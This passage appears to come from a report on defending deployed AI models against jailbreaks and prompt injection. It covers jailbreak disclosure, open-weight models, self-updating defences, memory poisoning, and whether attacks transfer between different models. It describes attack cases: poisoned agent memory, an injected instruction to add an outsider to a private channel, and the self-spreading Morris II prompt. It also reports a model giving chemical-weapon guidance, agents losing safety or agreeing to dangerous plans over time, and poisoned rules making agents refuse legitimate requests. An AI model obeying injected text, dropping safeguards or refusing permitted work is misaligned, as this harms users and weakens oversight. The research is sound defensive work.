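Developers can't patch a jailbreak until they know about it. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

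In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. For Google's products, he and Gleave found only a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods, such as the one Peng and colleagues used, can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

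Secrecy agreements can also slow repairs at other companies. When one jailbreak works on several developers' models, a researcher bound by an agreement with one of them may not be free to warn the others. Legal risk may discourage developers from answering reports at all, since a written record of a danger could help someone who later sues them.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement and can also report it to other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to the pressure that followed the suspension.

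They propose an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and set a period for repairs before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the Center's existing process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also explore how far this approach can carry over to AI.

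A clearing house could also publish how long repairs take. Developers now choose whether to release these figures, so a repair that took one business day is more likely to become public than one that took months. Better reporting would still miss jailbreaks found by people who mean to use them, since groups such as Boko Haram have no reason to tell a developer what works. Finding their attacks depends on monitoring.

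### Copies that nobody can patch

Open-weight models are fixed targets in the strictest sense, because a developer can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the old one. Most software users want a patch because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who wants a model to help with an attack has a reason to keep the old version.

Each working attack on a downloaded copy therefore lasts indefinitely. If the model has been out for t days and none of the attacks was known at release, the chance that at least one now exists is

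1 − exp(−λt)

If one new attack appears a month on average, the chance that at least one has appeared is 63% after one month, 95% after three and more than 99.99% after a year. These figures are optimistic for the defender, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and may not need a jailbreak.

The developer also loses its best chance of noticing the attack, because it cannot monitor a private machine. Companies that host open-weight models for others can still add filters and patch them, but this protects only their own services.

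These copies also limit what a patch to a commercial model can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of models in the K2 series. If an attacker can download a model that can do the same task, blocking the request on Fable 5 mainly inconveniences Anthropic's customers. Patching is more useful when the protected model can do something that no freely available model can, and that advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

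The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do its most important work before release. It can test for longer, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the weights of its most capable models. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned, although someone with the weights and the right data could still add that knowledge through further training.

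## Letting a deployed model or its defences learn

Manual patching is limited by how fast people can work. The Chinese security company Sangfor sells a filter that screens requests to AI models, and its staff used to add defences against at most three or four new threats a month. Since April 2026, software has done most of this work. Ming, Chen and colleagues report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that it dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose over two months. At their old pace, the staff would have handled at most eight.

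This is a mild form of *deployment-time adaptation*, in which a system's model, memory or surrounding defences change in response to what it encounters in use, without a developer deciding on every change. Sangfor's staff still confirm each new threat, but software writes the training examples, retrains the filter and tests it.

### Four things that can change

| What changes | How it works | What it could do to an attacker |
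|---|---|---|
| Stored notes or rules | The system records what happened and consults the record in later tasks | Stop a successful attack from working again, perhaps by the next task |
| An external filter | Software retrains the filter on new attacks | Block a whole class of attacks within hours or days |
| Temporary adjustments for one input | The system cleans up the input, or briefly alters the model, and then resets | Spoil attacks that depend on very precise changes to the input |
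| The weights | Training continues while the model is in use | Make the model itself harder to fool, even without a filter |

Goodfellow's argument against fixed models depends on a successful attack working again. Stored rules, retrained filters and new weights can all prevent that, provided that the system detects the attack and learns correctly from it. Temporary adjustments don't prevent repeat attacks because they last for only one answer. A model with an unchanging clean-up step is still a fixed system to an attacker, so an input that beats it once will beat it every time unless the step is random.

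### Adjusting to one input at a time

Researchers have studied temporary adjustments mostly in image classifiers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine such defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Their attacker knew how each defence worked and could alter every pixel slightly. All nine did worse than their inventors had reported, and none significantly improved on fixed defences.

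Four of the nine defences weakened the classifier they were supposed to protect. One of these had a reported accuracy of 57.8% on attacked pictures, but Croce and colleagues measured 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the same classifier without the defence. Another of the nine raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, though its inventors had reported 69.7%. It also made the classifier 176 times slower. The slowest of the nine took 518 times as long as an ordinary classifier.

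Some of the inflated figures came from using test tools built for fixed classifiers. AutoAttack, a standard tool, returns the original picture if it can't find an attack that works. The original test of the 57.8% defence ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then showed the results to the defended version, so most of the "attacks" in that test were unaltered pictures.

Newer defences of this kind report large gains for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. *FPT-Noise* (2025) raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.07% to 56.86%. It measured this with AutoAttack, although Croce and colleagues had warned that AutoAttack was not designed for such defences. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) estimates how much correction each picture needs, and reports gains across 12 datasets and several kinds of attack. But its formula for choosing the correction never changes, so an attacker who learned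 it would again face a fixed target.

### An immune system for AI

Sun and colleagues propose *safe-by-coevolution*, in which a system keeps training against attacks for as long as it runs and retains what it learns. They argue that developers mostly add safety after building a model, one known risk at a time, and that human testers can't keep up as models become more capable.

The R²AI design changes both filters and weights. A small, fast model screens inputs and outputs, and developers can retrain it often. A large, slow model writes the answers, handles difficult cases and keeps learning from experience. An automated attacker probes both models in a "safety wind tunnel", and a verifier checks whether they have failed. Attacks from real use feed into the wind tunnel to keep the simulated attacker realistic. If the system crosses a red line, it stops advancing until it has a new, verified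 starting point.

Sun and colleagues also offer a short proof that such a system would stay safe. It rests on two assumptions:

1. At some point, developers can build a system that is verifiably safe.
2. Whenever a system is safe, the updating process produces a next version that is also safe.

It follows by induction that every later version is safe. The logic is sound, but a sceptic would direct almost all objections at the second assumption. Suppose that each daily update has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety. The chance that at least one update in a year fails to do so is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. Stopping at a red line limits the damage only if something detects the failure in time.

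In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML published Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Position*, a version of the proposal with the same central claims. Raj and Deb (2026) make a related case in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, borrowing a method from military simulation. They would test every attacker against every defender and let the two populations take turns to evolve. They report no experiments, and they say nobody knows whether the process would stay stable with many groups updating on different schedules. It would also take a lot of computation, since 100 attackers and 100 defenders would require 10,000 tests per round, each running a language model.

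### Four systems from 2026

Other researchers have built and tested four systems that update themselves. Two change the written rules around a model whose weights stay fixed. The system in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) adds rules after each successful attack. HARD, from *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), rewrites an agent's security instructions and the checks on its actions. The other two systems train against an automated attacker. CoDeL, from *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), updates a model's weights, and DARWIN, from *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), updates a filter.

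The table shows how each system did against attacks that adapted to it, except for DARWIN, which was tested against types of attack left out of its training. The tests differ too much to rank the systems.

| System | Attack success for comparison | Attack success with the system | Still learning during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Evolving Defense | 50.0% with no defence | 7.8% | Yes |
| HARD | 30.1% with the best handmade defence | 26.5% | No |
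| CoDeL | 18.9% with the next-best defence | 8.1% | No |
| DARWIN | 54% with an early version of the filter | 26% | No |

Only Self-Evolving Defense learned while under attack. After each task, a separate call to the same language model reads the whole record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what to look for and how to respond, and files it with related rules. Before each later task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

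General rules protected the model much better than records of particular attacks. One automated attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests when the model had no memory and on 42% when the model could look up past attacks. Turning those attacks into rules reduced the success rate to 28%, and grouping related rules under broader ones reduced it to 18%. Broad immune memory has the same advantage against a pathogen that keeps changing.

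Le and colleagues also tested how much continued learning adds. In one long series of attacks, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the defence used rules learned from the first 100 requests and then frozen, and 9.4% when the defence kept learning. The frozen rules provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. A defender may be able to get most of the benefit by learning for a while, testing the result and then freezing it.

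Learning also made the agent slightly less useful. On one set of harmless tasks, its score fell from 66.9% to 64.7% with frozen rules and to 63.1% with continued learning. Some tasks involved steps that look harmful out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the new rules then blocked similar tasks.

HARD has a language model read records of failures, decide which part of the defence should have prevented each one, and edit that part. This helped more against attacks spread over several innocent-looking requests, which succeeded 12.1% of the time against HARD and 24.1% against the best handmade defence. The results depended a lot on which model did the editing. In a test with poisoned memory, GPT-5.5's edits cut attack success from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell,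 from 57.8% to 7.2%. Anyone who can cause failures has some influence over what HARD learns, because it learns from failed tasks, but Ruan and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could provoke edits like GPT-5.5's on purpose.

CoDeL and DARWIN are closer to GPT-Red, which OpenAI used to train a model before release. Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds in which an attacker searched for prompt injections and the defender trained on the ones that worked. The attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When only the attacker could adapt, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, as the theory of one-sided adaptation predicts. They then froze the defender, so outsiders had no updating process to manipulate. Attackers could still adapt to the frozen defender, and in another test, adaptive attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time.

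DARWIN's filter trains on harmful and harmless requests that its attacker has disguised. Each disguised request keeps the label of the original, so a disguise that fools the filter can't cause wrong labels in the training data. The jailbreak detector that trained on its own verdicts does run that risk. An outsider could publish decoy techniques for DARWIN to collect, but DARWIN adopts a technique only if it works against a test model.

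Training on harmless examples made the filter much less likely to block harmless requests. It let through 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That fell to 59% when the training data had no disguised harmless examples, and to 25% when it had no harmless examples at all.

Building the filter also produced an attacker that succeeded on 93.7% of a standard set of harmful requests to GPT-5.5. Qi and colleagues published the attacker's code. Raj and Deb recommend restricting access to attackers developed this way.

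### Attackers can choose the lessons

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, so it is unclear how much it had learned.

Many AI agents now keep notes between tasks, and attackers can tamper with those notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one attack that plants harmful records through ordinary queries and another that needs only a web page the agent reads. A planted instruction can outlast the session in which the agent picked it up, as *MemoryDojo* (2026) points out. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and look up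 notes more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover such attacks.

Attackers can target a defence's memory too. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked the learning process in Self-Evolving Defense. In a simulated office chat system, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in material that an agent would read. The agent followed the instruction, and the defence correctly classified this as harmful. But the defence then tended to write a rule against membership changes in general, although the problem was that the request came from an untrusted source.

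The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before the attack, but only 18 after a single poisoned task. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. It still did unrelated tasks normally and resisted the original prompt injection every time. Later harmless use raised the success rate to 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

More direct attacks failed. The judge ignored false claims of harm in all ten tests, and Noor and Jiang could not get their own instructions copied into the rules. The successful attack also required an agent that would follow the first injection, and three newer models did not follow it. Better training of the weights can therefore protect the learning process around them.

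Further evidence suggests that poisoning is more likely to make a defence refuse harmless requests than to let attacks through. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety memory that stores harmful cases alongside similar harmless ones. When an attacker corrupted 20% of its feedback, attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory would be more dangerous.

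Wrongful refusals can also build up without deliberate poisoning, much like autoimmunity. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Even correct updates can increase false alarms. In tests of *CAITLYN* (2026), which writes its own detection rules, attackers rewrote blocked inputs until 38 got through. One update then caught all 38 but raised false alarms from 0.4% to 2.0%. If each update added as much, the system would block about one harmless request in six after ten updates.

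Attackers can also keep a defence from learning. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only when it finds at least 30 similar conversations, so someone who uses a technique sparingly may never trigger an alert. Ming and colleagues also tested an earlier adaptive filter that updates when a request looks unusual. It never updated for two new kinds of harmful content, because the requests looked ordinary.

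### When the tests describe a system that no longer exists

A developer's safety tests describe the system at the time of testing. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, a test before the poisoned task would have shown the agent handling every legitimate membership request, but the same test afterwards would have shown it refusing most of them, although its weights had not changed.

Routine checks may miss a change that affects only one topic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied what happens to probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, when the model changes. In three cases, an attacker successfully tampered with an update so that it affected one topic, and a check on the probe's overall alarm rate detected none of them. Only one or two of 11,000 harmless prompts had scores that shifted by more than the normal variation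 between clean updates.

### Safety can wear away in ordinary use

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that makes an agent less safe. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), this can happen through changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools or way of organising its work. For instance, an agent that trains on its own output may refuse fewer harmful requests, and one that relies on past experience may pick up unsafe habits that override its original limits.

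A model that keeps learning can become less safe even without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) cites earlier findings that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks, in runs of up to 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals helped, but made the agents refuse too much. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that talked among themselves without people. Some that might have refused a dangerous plan at the start later agreed to it and added details, because the growing conversation influenced them more than their original instructions did.

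*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that a process that rewards only performance tends to remove safety, because safety often makes an agent slower or less capable. Similarly, once a parasite is gone, hosts tend to lose resistance that hinders their growth or reproduction. Each loss of safety may be too small to notice. If each generation complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before, compliance falls by about 40% over 50 generations. The 1% rate is hypothetical, and real agents might lose safety faster, more slowly or in sudden jumps.

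### Copies that stop being the same

If every customer's copy learns separately, the copies soon differ, and they can do so even after identical experiences. When Noor and Jiang repeated their attack on another model, the defence sometimes wrote a narrow rule and sometimes a broad one.

If a deployed copy of a model keeps learning, the developer may be unable to reproduce a failure that a customer reports, or to tell whether it came from the original model or from something the copy learned later. SEABench tries to separate these causes in a controlled test. To separate them after deployment, the developer would need a record of every change and the experience that led to it, and that record may include customers' private data.

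Sharing rules among copies would keep them more alike. Rules learned from an attack on one customer could then protect all the others, but one dishonest participant could also affect every copy. CAITLYN has an optional shared library of this kind, and an attacker could submit fake attack samples to it, so the system relies on safeguards where shared material enters each installation.

### Rules for products that change after approval

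Medical regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. For AI software, the plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

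The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, allows both automatic and manual updates. It also asks whether every device will receive the same update or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. The manufacturer therefore has to explain any divergence between copies before it happens.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Once the duties for these systems apply, a *substantial modification* will require a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. The Act also requires protection against data poisoning and against feedback loops in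 which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

Both sets of rules let a regulator approve a range of changes along with the product. This could suit a filter that adds defences against new jailbreaks while staying below a stated rate of false alarms. It is much less suitable for continually training a chatbot's weights, because the developer can't say in advance what the model will learn. Attackers would also supply some of the chatbot's training data, which is less of a problem for software that reads X-rays.

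### Limits that could keep the benefit

Changing only the filter avoids several of these problems. The model keeps the weights that the developer tested, and a bad update can't teach it anything dangerous. Sangfor's results suggest that a filter can learn a lot. In a test of role-play requests, the original filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless prompts, and the updated one blocked 1.7%. But a filter can't replace an agent's memory, which customers want for other reasons, so developers who offer memory need further safeguards.

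One safeguard is to test each change before it takes effect. Noor and Jiang's check generates eight legitimate requests similar to the attack and tests whether a proposed rule would block them. It also tests whether the rule ignores who made the request. If a rule is too broad, the system rewrites it up to twice. This raised the success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Giving the rule-writer one matching harmless example instead raised it to 82%. On another model the harmless example worked better, and neither method restored the original 100%. Some agents refused legitimate requests even when the rule correctly allowed them, so a test should cover the agent's behaviour as well as the wording of the rule.

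Developers also need a way to undo changes. Sangfor retrains its filter from the same base model each time, using all the examples it has kept, and can discard a bad version without leaving traces in the next one. Stored rules are easy to delete if the system records which task produced each one. Undoing a change to the weights is simple only if the developer kept the old version, and it also removes anything useful the model has learned since. To make the process harder to poison, Sangfor still has staff confirm each threat. Their checks take about two hours of a 16-to-24-hour process.

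Limiting how much a system can change in each update is not enough to protect its old defences, because small losses add up. Sangfor scores its filters out of 100, counting both missed threats and false alarms. It automatically releases any new version that scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than five points below the previous version on any old one. Five updates could therefore lower the score on an old threat by 25 points without breaking the rule. In practice, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over five updates. A stricter rule would also compare each version with the one that people originally tested.

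Any cap can also delay an urgent repair. A developer could let emergency rules take effect at once but expire after a few days unless someone reviews and renews them. An attacker might still get the system to write a bad rule, but the rule wouldn't last indefinitely.

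## Diversity among deployed models

Patching and learning change a defence over time. Another remedy is to use different defences at the same time, so that an attack that works on one system fails on others. Farmers and biologists have tested such mixtures for decades, and the benefit depends heavily on the parasite and on which hosts are mixed.

### Mixed rice and mixed bacteria

The glutinous (sticky) rice that people value highly in Yunnan, China, is susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers there planted it among resistant hybrid rice across five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Zhu and colleagues reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) that blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe than in plots of a single variety, and its yield was 89% higher. By the end of the trial, the farmers had stopped using fungicides, according to the agricultural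 network ECHOcommunity.

Both figures are for the susceptible rice only, which gained from having resistant neighbours. Some of the extra yield may have come from better light, since the glutinous plants stood taller than the hybrids. Zhu and colleagues also found that some combinations of varieties did not control blast.

Bacteria allow a more controlled test. Van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, took 48 strains of one bacterium, each with its own CRISPR memory of the same phage. Every strain was initially resistant to the phage. The team grew each strain on its own and also grew equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48 strains.

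When the phage faced the 48 strains one at a time, it evolved to overcome 43 of them within two days. In the mixtures of 24 and 48 strains, the team found no phage that could overcome any strain, and in the mixture of 48 the phage soon died out. A large mixture is more likely to include one of the few strains that the phage can't beat, but this doesn't explain the whole effect, because mixtures also did better than their best member did alone. *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities* reviews later experiments, which also found that phages die out more often when the bacteria's memories are diverse relative to the phages.

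Mixing bacteria that have different resistance protects them partly because a phage that enters a resistant cell dies. Most cells in the mixture resist any given mutant phage, so the phage population shrinks and produces fewer new mutants. A person whose jailbreak fails loses only one query and can try the same jailbreak on another model, so AI systems may benefit less from variety than bacteria do.

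Diversity also failed against phage that van Houte and colleagues had given a gene that disables CRISPR itself. These phage persisted however many bacterial strains they faced. The AI equivalent would be an attack on something that all language models share, such as a tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Where mixtures do little

Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined the results of 102 studies. The benefit varied greatly with the kind of study:

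| Kind of study | Parasitism in more diverse populations |
|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | About 50% lower |
| Experiments on other hosts | About 20% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | No consistent difference |

Crops may benefit most from diversity because breeders often rely on single resistance genes with large effects. Breeders also know which variety resists which disease, so they can choose varieties that complement each other. In natural populations, diversity may limit parasites, but parasites also give rare host types an advantage, so heavy infection can make a population more diverse.

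Biologists disagree about which parasites host diversity protects against. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, concluded that diversity protects hosts regardless of how many host species the parasite can infect. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, pooled the animal and bacterial data from both earlier analyses and found a statistically significant benefit only against parasites limited to one host species. For parasites with several host species, the estimated benefits were smaller and could have been due to chance. If Paplauskas is right, the value of diversity among AI models depends on how many attacks are similarly specialized.

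### What the attacker needs

Diversity can change how failures cluster without changing how many there are on average. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of breaking each of five models. If the five are copies of one model, the attack breaks all of them or none, whereas if they fail independently, it usually breaks one or none.

The last column of the table shows a case in between, where the five models have the same outcome 30% of the time and are independent otherwise. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together.

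| | Five copies of one model | Five independent models | Five models with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking at least one | 10% | 41% | 32% |
| Chance of breaking all five | 10% | 0.001% | 3% |
| Expected share broken | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who needs to break only one model is four times as likely to succeed against five independent models as against five copies of the same model, but one who needs to break all five independent models has almost no chance. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible will get the same number on average in either case, but is much less likely to get all of them or none if the models are independent.

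Correlation between the models' failures removes some of this benefit, and it affects the second row most. A correlation of 0.3 makes it 3,000 times as likely that all five models break, raising the chance to 3%. This figure can't be calculated only from how often pairs of models fail together, because it also depends on how attacks vary in strength. If attacks instead varied smoothly in strength (following a beta distribution), the same correlation would give a chance of 0.8%.

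Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this problem arises with any group of three or more models, and measured its size. On 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear to fail. But Chen found a similar gap on programming tasks, where a computer checked the answers by running the code.

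### How alike deployed models are

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some start from another company's open-weight model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

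Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so part of this agreement might arise even between models with nothing in common. But models from the same company agreed more often, and in a larger set of 349 models, those with the same architecture did too. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

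More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best models may therefore be less varied than one would expect from the number of companies. In Chen's tests of 15 models, the average correlation between errors on one set of questions was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families.

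Taking a vote among several models therefore helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it with a shared mistake.

### Whether attacks transfer

These errors were on questions that were not attacks. Models that make the same mistakes about law or maths may still differ in which attacks they resist, so direct tests of whether attacks on one model work on another are better evidence.

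The largest comes from a public contest in late 2025, in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

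Successful attacks did not always work again on the same model, so a transfer rate of 81% may be close to the highest possible. But contestants could adapt a successful attack to other models, which may have made transfer look more common than it would be for attacks developed separately.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on five other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. Some of this difference arises because GPT-5 fell for only 13% of the injections, while DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43%. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 89% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but these make up only about 27% of DeepSeek-R1's larger set of failures. Still, 89% is about twice the 43% expected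 if the two models failed independently.

Attacks transferred less in other tests. *CounterSteer* (2026) examined a contest in which some entrants resubmitted their successful attacks against a second model. Only 4 of 88 worked when that model had one type of defence, and 14 of 36 when it had another. The attacks may have been more specialised because entrants had designed them to defeat a particular defence as well as a particular model.

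Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to attack nine frozen defenders. Because the defenders differed, some attacks it tailored to one failed on the other eight, but training against that variety also made GPT-Red a more versatile attacker.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) helps explain why the results differ so much. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer to a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented text internally in similar ways. Training one model on another's answers to harmless questions made jailbreaks transfer better between them. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers may therefore copy some of the rival's weaknesses, even if none of those answers is harmful.

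### Attackers who can choose their model

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one capable model that will give them, so the first row of the earlier table applies. Models also differ greatly in how hard they are to break. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking each of four models and a 50% chance of breaking a fifth. The attacker then has a 52% chance of breaking at least one. Making the four strong models unbreakable would reduce that only to 50%, whereas halving the weak model's risk would reduce it to 28%.

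The cost of a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between providers, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could choose the provider with the weakest defences. They propose a minimum standard that would require every leading developer to block well-known kinds of jailbreak with defences that several companies already use. For this kind of misuse, strengthening the weakest provider's defences helps more than adding variety among models. The weakest provider matters less if its model can't do the task, so developers of the most capable models have the most reason to agree on a standard.

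Prompt injection is different because the victim chooses the model. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually has to attack whichever agents visit it, so a customer with a robust model keeps most of that model's protection even if other visitors use weak ones. An attacker can still design a separate attack for each popular model, but that takes more work than reusing one attack.

### Attacks that spread between agents

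Some prompt injections could spread like a disease. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another in a test environment. They named it Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

A mixture of models could slow such an attack, for the same reason that a mixture of rice varieties slows blast. Suppose each infected assistant sends the prompt to three others, and four models are equally common. The prompt always works on the model its author designed it for, and works on each of the other three with probability t. Each infected assistant then infects, on average,

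3 × (1/4 + 3/4 × t)

others. If this number is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

| Chance of working on the other models (t) | New infections per infected assistant | New infections in the fifth round, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the same as a monoculture | 3 | 243 |
| 44% | 1.74 | 16 |
| 11% | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5% | 0.85 | Less than 1 |

The 44% is the lowest transfer rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured for attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and the 4.5% is the lowest in *CounterSteer*. At 44%, the mixture greatly slows the outbreak and gives developers time to respond, but doesn't stop it. At 4.5%, the outbreak ends by itself. Neither rate comes from a self-spreading prompt, which would probably transfer less often because it has to make each new model pass it on as well as obey it.

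The calculation also assumes that assistants contact one another at random. But a company often gives all its staff the same assistant, and the staff write mostly to each other. The world could then use four models in equal numbers while every office remained a monoculture, like a field of one rice variety that gets no protection from other varieties grown elsewhere.

### The argument over Microsoft

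Computer security researchers had a similar dispute in the 2000s. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Because most of the world's computers ran the same software, one flaw could expose nearly all of them, and a worm could spread from one to the next. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report.

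In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied that the danger depends on what the attacker exploits. Many attacks succeed because someone has set up a computer badly, and administrators make fewer such mistakes when they have only one system to learn. For attacks on flaws in the code, they recommended artificial diversity, in which every computer runs the same program but software automatically varies internal details, such as where the program keeps things in memory. An attack that relies on one arrangement then fails on most machines, and users notice no difference.

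Rice growers in Niigata, Japan, have used the same approach with Koshihikari, a popular variety. Breeders produced a set of lines that differ in their resistance to blast but have the same eating quality. Farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005 (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022, *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*). Growers have to maintain the mixture by monitoring which races of the blast fungus are spreading and changing the proportions of seed to match.

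An AI developer could similarly run the same model behind filters that vary between servers. This would probably stop attacks that depend on exact wording or on precise calculations about one filter. It would do less against a persuasive argument that works on the model itself, because such an argument doesn't depend on small details. Attackers could also resend a failed request until it reached a server with a weaker filter, unless the developer assigned each account to one filter.

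### What variety costs

A customer who uses several models has to test each one, keep up with its updates and wait for its developer to release patches. Suppose attackers find one new attack a month on each model, and each patch takes three days. By the exposure formula for patching, a single model is vulnerable about 10% of the time, and at least one of five independent models is vulnerable 39% of the time. If breaking into any one of the five gives access to the same database, the customer is less safe than with a single model.

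Adding a weaker model for diversity also raises the average risk. In the 2025 contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that moved half its agents from Claude to Gemini would have raised its average from 0.5% to 4.5%. It might accept that increase if the failure of every agent at once would be a disaster and separate failures were easy to repair. A hospital that keeps a second provider in reserve can get much of the benefit of diversity without exposing patients' data to both systems every day.

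### Providers, versions and layers

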